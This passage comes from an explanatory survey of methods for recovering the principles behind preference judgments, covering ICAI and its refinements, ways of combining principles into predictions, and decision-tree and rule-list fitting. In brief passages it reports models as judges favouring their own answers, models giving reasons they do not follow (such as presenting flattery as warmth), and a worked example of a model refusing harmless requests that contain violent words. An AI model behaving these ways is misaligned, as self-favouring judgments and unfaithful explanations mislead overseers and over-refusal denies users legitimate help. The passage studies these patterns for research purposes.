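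A much simpler method beat the constitution on flipped labels in the smaller experiment. Asking GPT-4o for the better answer and then predicting the other one scored 72.3%, compared with 66.4% for the constitution. The same method would have scored about 66% in the larger rerun. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few perverse principles may push a model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its usual judgments even where no principle applies. Part of the constitution's 66.4% may therefore come from GPT-4o reversing its own preferences.

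With small training sets, principles can also make the list by chance. "Select the response that includes redundant information" came first in both the best and the median constitution for the normal AlpacaEval labels. On all 648 pairs, a nearly identical principle matched the labels only 44.7% of the time, though that test used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator instead of GPT-4o.

ICAI can also detect differences between groups of people. Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions for two groups from PRISM, a dataset of conversations on values and controversial topics. The group that favoured the model Mistral-7b seemed to like concise answers, while the other group's lists often included a preference for more detail. The first group's constitution raised agreement with that group's labels from 58.3% to 77.2%, while the second group's constitution lowered agreement with those same labels to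 50.0%. The samples were too small to hold out test pairs, with 30 choices in the first group and 80 in the second. The comparison still suggests that the lists reflect a particular group's judgments, not only generic advice about good writing.

### Which steps matter

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed the steps one at a time to see what each contributes. The scores below are average percentages over six runs. The first three rows use GPT-3.5-Turbo with rule-based labels, and the last uses GPT-4o with flipped human labels.

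| Labels | No list | Full ICAI | No testing or filtering | No removal of duplicates | One neutral prompt | Five pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, colours, ice cream | 37.8 | 86.7 | 51.7 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| True, helpful, polite | 100.0 | 92.2 | 69.4 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 98.3 |
| The same, flipped | 0.0 | 84.4 | 31.1 | 83.9 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 26.9 | 66.4 | 40.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 72.1 |

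Testing and filtering matter most. Replacing them with a random selection from the proposed principles cut accuracy on flipped AlpacaEval from 66.4% to 40.8%, which is worse than chance. The discoverer's guesses sound plausible even when they are wrong, and only the votes on other pairs show which are right.

The other changes had mixed effects. Showing the discoverer five pairs at once gave the best result on AlpacaEval but did worse than the standard method on two of the rule-based datasets. A principle that has to explain five choices may be more general, but the five pairs may also have nothing in common. Keeping duplicate principles hardly changed some scores and raised the AlpacaEval score, perhaps because repeating a principle makes the model follow it when it otherwise wouldn't. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 8 points for full ICAI on AlpacaEval,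 so differences of a few points mean little.

### Rewriting weak principles

ICAI never improves a principle after proposing it. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many candidates fitted only the pair they came from. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. Principles this narrow can also end up in the final list. In one ICAI run by Clifford and colleagues on AlpacaEval's human labels, half of the 30 selected principles applied to at most 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520. The principles' median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs and 59.7% on the test pairs.

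Their refinement procedure, ICAI+, published in June 2026, changes only the discovery stage. It sets aside up to 100 labelled training pairs and tests each candidate on them one pair at a time. After 20 or 50 pairs, depending on the model, it drops any principle that applies to less than 2% or 4% of them. It also drops principles that are right less than 55% of the time, once they have applied to more than a few pairs. This avoids testing bad candidates on the whole training set.

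If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer uses a few pairs where it succeeded and a few where it failed to rewrite it to be more general and less ambiguous. For example, if "prefer the shorter answer" worked for recipes and directions but failed when users were grieving, the discoverer might add "unless the user needs comfort". The new version has to pass the same tests. The procedure continues until it has 50 principles, from which the researchers select a final list. They used slightly higher thresholds in one of their 18 combinations of dataset and model.

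In a test of whether rewriting adds anything to filtering, majority votes over ten rewritten principles predicted human labels significantly better than votes over ten that had passed the filter unchanged. The benefit to a full list depends on the executor. When a language model read the list, average held-out accuracy across the 18 combinations rose by only one point, from 64.5% to 65.5%.

The rewritten principles are also much longer. In the two ten-principle lists that Clifford and colleagues print side by side, the ordinary ICAI principles average 9 words and the rewritten ones about 17. Many of the extra words state exceptions, as in the principle that favours "concrete feature specifics, except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". If a list's length is meant to show how complicated a judge's values are, counting principles would miss this difference.

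Different discoverers can also produce very different lists from the same data. From human choices in PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting the user to say more, managing cash flow and avoiding previous recipe failures. With these ordinary ICAI lists, the two models predicted held-out choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of runs because the scores were close, so the example doesn't show how often such different lists predict equally well.

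### Other ways to propose principles

Several researchers have tried to give the discoverer better material than a single labelled pair. Kostolansky's first method ended up grouping pairs by topic. A later version by Kostolansky and Manyika starts from a seed constitution and revises it repeatedly, scoring each principle by how much it raises the probability that a model gives the right label. Findeis and colleagues note that this should be less noisy than counting votes, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

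Henneking and Beger revived the idea of grouping pairs first, but grouped them by the difference between the two answers. They subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's, using separate embeddings for content, style and sentiment. They then put three representative pairs from each promising group into one prompt. In a simpler version, they kept ICAI's order of steps, asked for more general principles, and picked the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one.

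Both versions outscored ordinary ICAI on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated from 1 to 5. On 500 test pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, ordinary ICAI scored 71.2%, the simpler version 73.8% and the grouped version 76.2%. Adding the ratings to the simpler version's prompt raised its score to 76.8%, so the strength of a preference seems to help the discoverer infer the reason for it.

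On Anthropic's human labels for harmlessness, where the two answers often differ only subtly, all three methods scored between 60% and 61%. An unrelated constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same pairs, so most of the methods' apparent accuracy did not come from the extracted principles.

A debate can produce more candidates from the same pair. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a model argue about each choice from the viewpoints of several personas, then derives principles from the competing explanations. On two benchmarks of creative preferences, this method predicted choices better on average than ordinary principle-based methods. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but that is weak evidence of predictive accuracy, since a model can prefer a well-written list that predicts badly.

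Another option is to ask the judges for their reasons. Two answers usually differ in several ways, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas point out in *From Weights to Words* (2026), so a choice alone seldom reveals which difference mattered. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers ask for clarification. The judge preferred the longer answer, which identifies the two unclear words, because the other seemed snarky in asking the user to rephrase "in English". A discoverer that saw only the choice might well conclude that the judge likes detail.

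Bell and colleagues turn such written reasons into principles, group them, and summarise the five most central principles in each group. They then score each principle by dividing its number of correct predictions by the number of relevant cases plus nine. A principle that is right in three cases out of three scores 25%, while the numbered-list principle, with 58 out of 79, would score 66%. The formula therefore lowers the scores of rare principles without imposing a fixed cut-off.

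In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the resulting constitution to an ICAI one for their own use. However, half of its principles came from general statements about how AI should behave, not from reasons for particular choices. The survey also measured what people liked, so it doesn't show whether the list predicts judgments better.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for ways the answers in a dataset differ, without using the labels or asking a model to guess the reasons for them. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words based on five pairs where it is strong, and they keep the description only if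 it matches the feature's values on other pairs. Finally, they fit a regression to see which features predict the labels, holding the difference in length constant.

Across seven datasets, mostly with human labels, the features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI. For example, users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, strongly tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies a similar method to six datasets, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal.

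Finding the features before looking at the labels separates what a dataset could reveal from what the judge prefers. If both answers in every pair are equally honest, those pairs can't show how much the judge cares about honesty. The main weakness is that text embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, which is why Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers. In the invented example, their method could easily have found "prefer the shorter answer" and missed "prefer the answer without factual errors". The regression also uses the numerical features rather than their written descriptions, so a list of those descriptions might predict less well.

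### When a model supplies the labels

None of these studies was designed to recover a language model's own values from its judgments. The UltraFeedback experiment by Henneking and Beger comes closest, because GPT-4 produced that dataset's ratings. Their 76.2% therefore roughly measures agreement with GPT-4's judgments, though only on pairs whose ratings clearly differed.

A model is in some ways easier to study than a human judge. It can judge thousands of new pairs, including pairs built to separate two rival principles, as in the example of the closing offer. If the model's weights are available, its internal features may also suggest candidate principles. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this idea to a reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe the features. One feature associated with preferred answers concerns privacy, respect and responsible communication.

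The target model can also give reasons for its choices, as Bell and colleagues' human judges did. Those reasons may be false, since models sometimes endorse principles they don't follow. They are still useful as candidates, because the testing step checks them like any other guess.

Using the target model for the other jobs causes problems. If it is the executor, it can reproduce its own judgments up to the consistency ceiling without reading any list, so a high score is not evidence for the principles. The dataset favouring true, helpful and polite answers is an accidental example. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched all 30 labels in all six runs with no list, so the labels were in effect its own judgments. Adding a constitution lowered its agreement to 92.2%, which on its own could suggest that the five principles explained the model very well.

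The target model is also a poor choice of annotator for vague principles. If asked which answer is "more helpful", it may name the one it prefers. "Select the more helpful answer" would then apply to nearly every pair, predict nearly every choice correctly, and rank at the top in ICAI, but a human reader would learn almost nothing from it. Using a different annotator makes this less likely, though it may understand the principle differently from the target model. Principles about features that anyone can check, such as numbered lists, are safer.

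The target model may fail to propose the principles that matter most. A model that favours flattery might explain its choices as a preference for warmth, and testing cannot recover a principle that nobody proposed. ICAI's prompt for bad traits helps with this problem. Replacing the two standard prompts with a single neutral one cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the flipped rule-based labels from 84.4% to 62.8%. Collecting candidates from several other models also makes sense, since different models propose different principles and testing will discard most of the bad ones.

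## Turning a list of principles into predictions

ICAI tests each principle separately, so the finished list doesn't specify what to predict when two principles favour different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three principles for medical questions: be accurate, refer the user to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Each is reasonable, but the best reply depends on which takes precedence.

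Suppose a list contains those principles in this order:

1. Prefer the answer that reduces the patient's anxiety.
2. Prefer the more accurate answer.
3. Prefer the answer that refers the user to an expert.

In an invented case, a user has been tired for weeks and can't concentrate. Answer A names several possible causes, including diabetes and depression, and advises the user to see a doctor. Answer B assures the user that they are healthy and only need more sleep. Principle 1 favours B, while principles 2 and 3 favour A. A majority vote therefore predicts A, but a priority order, in which the first applicable principle decides, predicts B. A language model that reads the list and both answers would probably choose A, because false reassurance might delay a diagnosis.

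Now suppose a frightened passenger asks during a flight whether turbulence can bring down the plane. Answer A explains how rarely turbulence damages an airliner, mentions the injuries it does cause, and suggests asking the crew. Answer B tells the passenger that the plane is safe and to breathe slowly. The principles favour the same answers as before, so the vote still predicts A and the priority order still predicts B. The language model might now predict B, because the extra accuracy is of little use to someone who is panicking. A vote or a priority order always makes the same prediction when the principles favour the same answers, but a language model also reads the answers themselves, so its prediction can change.

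Even a short list of principles is compatible with many decision rules. Each of the three principles can favour A, favour B or not apply, which gives 27 patterns. Leaving out the pattern where nothing applies, and counting patterns that differ only by swapping A and B as one, leaves 13. In seven of these, all the applicable principles agree. In the other six, the principles conflict and either option could win, so the list allows $2^6 = 64$ decision rules. With five principles, there are 90 conflicting patterns and $2^{90}$ possible rules.

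Scoring the answers on each principle doesn't solve the problem either, because the result can depend on how the principles are weighted. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two replies to a question about getting to campus, each of which meets a different two of four criteria. If the first reply's criteria carry weights of 0.35 each and the other two carry 0.15 each, the first reply wins 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

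Researchers often let the model decide how to weigh the principles. The judge prompt in *PReMISE* (2026), for example, tells the model to decide for itself which criteria matter in each case. Adding a rule for resolving conflicts to the list would help, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that rules of interpretation need interpreting too. Caputo, who quotes Hart in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), proposes supplementing principles with decided cases, which would make the description longer.

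Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two datasets of human choices about safety, using GPT-4o to judge each pair of answers under one principle at a time. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either the applicable principles all agreed or none favoured an answer.

### Annotators, executors and what to measure

Most executors take only the annotator's votes as input, not the answers themselves, so it helps to measure the annotator and the executor separately.

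Let $v_{ij}$ be the annotator's vote for principle $j$ on case $i$: $+1$ if the principle favours answer A, $-1$ if it favours B, and $0$ if it doesn't apply. A principle's coverage is the share of cases where its vote is non-zero. A majority vote predicts A if $\sum_j v_{ij}$ is positive and B if it is negative. A priority order uses the first non-zero vote. Both need a default for cases where no principle applies, and the majority vote also needs one for ties. Clifford and colleagues broke ties by choosing A.

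*Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of cases in which the executor gives the same answer as the original judge. It is the same as fidelity when the original judge is the target model and the cases are unseen. *Agreement between executors* is the share of cases in which two executors give the same answer, whether or not it matches the original judge's. Two equally accurate executors can still disagree often, because they may be right about different cases.

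### Five executors with the same principles

Clifford and colleagues published the main comparison of executors so far in June 2026. They used human choices from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), so their accuracy figures measure agreement with people. Six models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI each produced lists of 30 principles, once with ordinary ICAI and once with ICAI+, which rewrites weak principles. The table gives percentages on held-out pairs, averaged across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The error bars on the accuracies are roughly two to three points.

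| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Boosted trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Priority order | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

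A decision tree is a series of questions, here about the votes, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees.

With refined principles, the vote is almost as accurate as the judge, but the two still disagree on 21.6% of pairs. Each pair has only two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Their accuracies imply that only the judge is right on about 11% of all pairs, and only the vote on about 10%. With the original principles, these figures are 15% and 11%. Refinement therefore removed most of the judge's advantage, but a list's predictions still depend on which executor applies it, which matters for any attempt to treat the list's length as a measure of complexity.

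The vote beat the judge in none of the 18 combinations with the original principles, but in seven with the refined ones. The remaining gap comes entirely from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model. Averaged over the other five models, the refined vote and the judge are level. On AlpacaEval, GPT-5.4-nano scored 66.4% as a judge, but a vote over its annotations scored only 57.0%. A model can apparently pick the better answer fairly well while failing to work out which answer each of 30 principles favours.

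The vote also lost more accuracy on new cases. With the original principles, its accuracy fell from 69.5% on training pairs to 60.7% on test pairs, while the judge's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. The vote lost more partly because Clifford and colleagues selected the principles to maximise its accuracy on the training pairs. The judge's smaller drop would also be expected if much of its accuracy came from preferences it had before it was given the list.

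To study how judges combine criteria when they have no text to read, Pan and colleagues gave six open models only a list of which answer won on each of five criteria. The prompt required a verdict of "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted and banned majority voting. With reasoning turned off, the models still chose a winner in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 instances where a model chose the same winner after the researchers swapped the two answers, it chose the answer that had won on more criteria.

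When small models are given only the votes, they seem to count them. This suggests Clifford and colleagues' judges differed from the vote mainly because they read the answers themselves, though their lists were also longer and their models were different. Reasoning nearly eliminated rule-breaking, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments by three models. However, it can't supply a trade-off that the list omits. When GPT-6.1-sol judged ordinary text without a rule for conflicts, it did not state the trade-off behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

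### Why a small tree can't count votes

The single decision tree scored lowest with both sets of principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest that this may be because trees represent majority votes very inefficiently. They prove that if $d$ is odd, a tree that computes the exact majority of $d$ votes needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves (end points that each give a prediction).

The proof counts the cases that each leaf can handle. Suppose every principle applies, so each vote is for A or B. On the way to a leaf that predicts A, the tree must have seen at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A. If it had seen fewer, all the votes it hadn't checked could be for B, and B would have the majority. That leaves at most $(d-1)/2$ unchecked votes, so the leaf covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ patterns. By symmetry, A wins in exactly half of all patterns, or $2^{d-1}$. The number of leaves that predict A is therefore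 at least

$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$$

For 31 principles, the bound is $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves, although the rule itself takes one sentence: "choose the answer that more principles favour".

The true minimum is much higher, at about 601 million leaves. The path to a leaf that predicts A must include at least 16 votes for A. When A wins by 16 votes to 15, the path must therefore include all of A's votes, so no two patterns with this result can share a leaf. The tree needs $\binom{31}{16}$, or about 300 million, leaves for A alone, and as many again for B. A tree that counts votes until one side reaches 16 has exactly this total.

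A decision tree needs only $2d+1$ leaves to represent a priority order over $d$ principles, or 63 leaves for 31 principles. At each principle the tree predicts A, predicts B or moves on to the next, and one last leaf covers cases where no principle applies. Limiting a tree's size to keep it readable therefore pushes it towards priority rules. With refined principles, Clifford and colleagues' trees gave the same answer as the priority order on 95.5% of test pairs, compared with 83.7% for the majority vote.

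A small tree may still approximate a majority, because many principles don't apply to a given pair and near-duplicates tend to favour the same answer. If 31 votes were instead independent coin tosses, any single vote would match the majority only 57% of the time.

Adding up several trees avoids the problem. If 31 trees each check one vote, the sum of their outputs gives the exact majority, and the trees have 62 leaves in total if every principle applies. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that somewhat fewer trees are enough if each may be larger. For example, $n-2$ trees whose sizes grow no faster than $n^2$ can compute the majority of $n$ votes. Boosted trees are also added together, which may be why they did about as well as the vote.

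The tree's low score is therefore weak evidence against the principles, because the judges may have weighed many considerations at once, which a small tree can't express. The priority order's weakness is that judges may not rank principles strictly. Buyl and colleagues checked which principle won each time two of them conflicted, and in the human choices they examined in detail, no principle always won.

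They modelled this with a softer kind of priority. Each principle $c$ receives a weight $w_c$, and the probability that a judge sides with $c$ over $c'$ is

$$\sigma(w_c - w_{c'}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}$$

as in chess ratings. If the weights differ by 1, the heavier principle should win about 73% of conflicts. They fitted these weights to language models' own choices as well, and compared the resulting rankings with the human ones. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, DeepSeek-V3 put 52.8% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labellers, about as many as a random ranking would. On another safety dataset, the figure was only 16.1%. So even with the same principles, a priority order that predicts people's choices may predict a model's choices badly.

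### Models read the same principle differently

Every executor that uses votes depends on the annotator. To test how much the choice of annotator matters, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of six models and had all six models annotate the same pairs. With the original principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both thought it did, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured, where guessing would give 50%. After refinement, agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, and agreement on the favoured answer rose only to 73.0%.

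Some of the disagreement is noise. When the same model annotated the original principles again, its votes matched its earlier ones only 80.5% of the time, even at temperature 0. If every vote is equally noisy, the model departs from its usual vote about 11% of the time.

The two agreement rates also give a rough estimate of how often the models really interpret a principle differently. Let $q$ be the share of votes on which two models' usual readings differ. They should match 80.5% of the time when their usual readings agree and 19.5% of the time when they differ, so

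$$0.805(1-q) + 0.195q = 0.722$$

and $q$ is about 14%. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano averaged 66% agreement and the other pairs 75%, so the true figure probably varies a lot between models.

Annotator errors affect some executors more than others. A priority order follows the first applicable principle, so one wrong vote on that principle changes the prediction. With a majority vote, if nine principles apply and split seven to two, the annotator has to get three of the seven wrong to change the prediction. Near-duplicate principles weaken this protection, since an annotator that misreads one will probably misread the others.

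Official principles are no easier to apply consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in over 85% of them, so two models picked at random would agree on those rules at most 66% of the time.

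Stronger models have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three frontier models checked answers against OpenAI's published specification and reached only moderate agreement, because they interpreted its principles and wording differently.

Disagreement fell when He and colleagues told the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. The benefit depended on the rule, and anyone using the list also has to know the instruction.

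Perfect agreement between annotators wouldn't guarantee good predictions, because the original judge may apply the principles differently from all of them. Pan and colleagues tested this with human raters who had scored answers on several criteria and given an overall verdict. Their executor predicted a winner only when one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Across 2,707 comparisons, it contradicted a rater's verdict 0.6% of the time when given that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when given the average of other raters' scores. The gap was similar with scores from just one other rater, so averaging did not cause it.

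Buyl and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' judgments. When GPT-4o's annotations showed that all the applicable principles agreed, GPT-4o's overall choice went against them less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice went against them in 7–9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3's in 8–16%, depending on the dataset. Buyl and colleagues note that GPT-4o also supplied the annotations, so its low figure probably reflects agreement with itself.

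### The empty-list baseline

An executor may predict many judgments correctly without any help from the list, so its accuracy means little without the empty-list baseline. If $F(C)$ is its accuracy with list $C$ and $F(\varnothing)$ is the baseline on the same cases, the gain is

$$G(C) = F(C) - F(\varnothing)$$

Only $G(C)$ can be credited to the list, because the executor would have reached $F(\varnothing)$ anyway.

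With no principles, a majority vote ties on every case, so always choosing A is right about half the time if the order of the answers is random. The refined vote's 64.6% is therefore a gain of about 15 points over this baseline.

A language-model judge often has a much higher baseline. Clifford and colleagues compared five executors but didn't include a judge without a list. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 72.6% of AlpacaEval's human labels with no constitution. On the same dataset, GPT-4o scored 68.0% with Clifford and colleagues' refined principles. The test pairs and prompts differed, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure the list's effect. Clifford and colleagues' judge and vote had similar scores, but the list may still have added nothing to the judge's accuracy.

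Findeis and colleagues also adapted PopAlign, a method in which a model makes up its own principles for each pair without seeing any labels. GPT-4o matched 69.1% of the AlpacaEval labels with these principles, slightly more than the 68.5% it matched with an extracted constitution. So an accuracy in the high sixties is not evidence that a list captures anything specific to those labellers.

The baseline also affects comparisons between executors. Findeis and colleagues gave one constitution, which GPT-4o had written for the flipped AlpacaEval labels, to three models:

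| Executor | No list (%) | With list (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 70.0 | 43.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2 | 58.9 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9 | 59.7 | 22.7 |

Opus and Haiku reached nearly the same accuracy, but the list raised Opus's score by about 12 points more than Haiku's. The prompts with and without the list also differed in wording, so part of each gain may come from the wording. A cleaner baseline would delete the principles and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

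In small samples, predictions made with a list of principles can score high even when the list adds little. Findeis and colleagues studied two Chatbot Arena users, one of whom had made nine choices. GPT-4o matched eight of those choices without a list and an average of 8.5 (94.4%) with that user's personal constitution, a gain of half a choice.

Current models may also rely very little on the criteria they are given. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank answers to 100 medical questions with and without five criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The models put a pair of answers in the same order 91.5% of the time whether or not they had the criteria, and they favoured their own answers either way. Someone who saw only the rankings made with the criteria could easily conclude that the criteria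 explained them.

A small gain doesn't prove that a list is wrong. If the executor already prefers accurate answers, adding "prefer the more accurate answer" will change few of its predictions, even if the target model follows that principle. The gain can also be negative, as it was for GPT-4o on the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, perhaps because the model focused on a few principles and neglected things it would normally consider. Gain measures how much a list helps a particular executor, and the same list may be more informative to a reader with no preferences of their own.

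Comparing the vote with a 50% baseline can also overstate how well the list predicts, because the annotator may bring in its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues' prompt told the annotator to choose the answer that "fits better overall" when uncertain, so for a vague principle the vote could reflect which answer the annotator preferred. An unrelated list provides a check because any accuracy above chance that it produces probably comes from the annotator or the executor. Henneking and Beger's extracted principles for harmlessness scored more than ten points above chance, but only about four points above the unrelated list about cats and dogs.

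## Fitting decision trees and symbolic rules to moral choices and refusals

Researchers can describe every case with the same set of features and let an algorithm find the rules, instead of having a language model propose principles in English. If the cases are pairs of patients who need a kidney, the features might be each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. A rule such as "choose the younger patient" leaves an annotator much less to interpret than "choose the fairer option" does. But the rules can only use features that someone thought to include.

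### Growing and pruning a tree

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the features of each case.
2. Put each case to the target model and record its judgment.
3. Fit a decision tree, an ordered rule list or a weighted score to those judgments.
4. Prune the result by removing parts that improve the predictions too little to justify their length.
5. Measure fidelity on cases held out from the start.

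Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 requests. Someone who always predicts that the model will answer is right 60% of the time. A table of features records whether each request concerns something that can seriously injure people, whether it contains a violent word such as "kill", and whether it asks how to prevent or treat an injury.

The usual algorithm tries splitting on each feature and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A common measure is *Gini impurity*, the probability that two random draws from a group have different outcomes. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the group, the impurity is $2p(1-p)$. The full set of 100 requests has an impurity of 0.48.

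| Feature | Refused if yes | Refused if no | Average impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can injure people | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.300 |
| Prevention or treatment | 2 of 20 | 38 of 80 | 0.435 |
| Violent word | 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.460 |

The tree therefore splits on injury first. If it predicts a refusal for the 50 dangerous topics and an answer for the other 50, it is right in 80 cases. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. Among the dangerous topics, the model refused only 1 of the 10 requests about prevention or treatment, but 34 of the other 40. Splitting on this feature raises the number of correct predictions to 88.

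Among the harmless topics, the model refused 4 of 20 requests with a violent word ("How do I kill a frozen program?") and 1 of the other 30. Splitting on violent words lowers the impurity slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17, but the tree still predicts an answer on both sides. A common way to prune is to add a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. If the penalty equals two errors, pruning keeps the prevention split, which removes eight errors, and drops the violent-word split, which removes none. The pruned tree is shorter, but it no longer shows that this model is six times as likely to refuse a harmless request when it contains a violent word.

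The same rules also work as an ordered list: if the topic can't injure anyone, predict an answer; otherwise, if the request is about prevention or treatment, predict an answer; otherwise, predict a refusal. They can also be written as a weighted score, where a topic that can injure someone adds one point, a request about prevention or treatment subtracts one, and a total above zero means refusal. All three versions make identical predictions here. With more features their predictions can differ, since a score can add up many weak considerations and a tree can let one feature matter only when another is present.

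An algorithm that builds a decision tree one split at a time can miss a pattern that depends on two features together. Suppose a model refuses exactly when one of two features is present without the other, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature changes the refusal rate by itself, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve the tree's predictions, although a tree that split on both would predict every case correctly.

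### TREPAN and CORELS

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik used trees this way in TREPAN, their 1996 algorithm for extracting a tree from a trained neural network. As an ordinary tree grows, each split leaves fewer cases in each branch to learn from. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that fit a branch's conditions and having the network label them. The same approach suits language models. In the refusal example, only ten requests concerned preventing or treating injuries from dangerous things, but a researcher could write two hundred more and give them to the model.

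TREPAN's splits can also test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. A tree can then represent a majority of 31 votes with one split, "at least 16 of 31", while an ordinary tree needs hundreds of millions of leaves. The size of a tree therefore depends heavily on the kinds of split the algorithm allows.

CORELS, which Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2017, finds the best ordered rule list for a given set of yes-or-no features. It minimises

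$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule has to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS doesn't have to score every list, because it can often prove that no list with a certain beginning will beat the best one found so far. A completed search shows that no other list from those features has a better total on the training cases. This is helpful if the length of the list is supposed to mean something, since a tree grown one split at a time may be long only because of a poor early choice. The guarantee says nothing about features missing from the table.

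### Where the features come from

Features are easiest to get when researchers build the cases themselves. If they use a program to generate a dilemma about two elderly pedestrians and a child, they already have the ages as data. Ordinary requests and stories have to be labelled first. A language model can label them and can also propose the features.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) took this approach with human judgments in *Morality is Contextual*. They had 101 people blame, support or stay neutral about the actions in 300 short scenarios, such as a farmer shooting a stranger who approaches his barn at night. For each type of action, they grouped scenarios with similar mixtures of responses. A language model then proposed yes-or-no features that distinguished the groups, such as "armed attacker" and "late at night", and the researchers fitted weights to them. The resulting model predicted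 the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. Guessing among the three responses would score about 33%, so the features helped, but 60% is still low.

Morlat and colleagues told the language model to avoid evaluative features. Whoever fills in the table for a feature such as "the shooting was justified" or "the request is inappropriate" has already made the judgment that the rules are meant to predict. The principle "select the more helpful answer" has the same flaw.

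The target model's own reasons are another source of features. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, had a model classify a text, state how probable its answer was, and list its reasons with a weight for the importance of each. They condensed the reasons to five and changed the weights slightly at random. Then they showed the model the same text and reasons with the new weights and recorded its new probability. After many repetitions, they fitted a linear equation

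$$p = \beta_1 w_1 + \dots + \beta_5 w_5$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on reason $i$ and $\beta_i$ shows how strongly that weight moves the probability $p$.

In tests of four models on film reviews, requests that only look harmful, and hate speech, the equations explained an average of 16% to 42% of the variation in the models' probabilities, depending on the model and task. Low figures were more common where the model was nearly certain, because its probability then hardly varied.

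Chen and colleagues also rewrote the texts to match the changed weights, so that a "thoroughly uninteresting" comedy became a "somewhat engaging" one. The equations predicted the new probabilities better than a constant guess. However, they used weights that the model itself reported for the rewritten text, so this mainly tests whether a model's reasons and answers are consistent. Each equation also applies only to texts close to the original, so for a rule list that covers many cases, LAMP is more useful as a source of candidate features.

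### Can models report their own weights?

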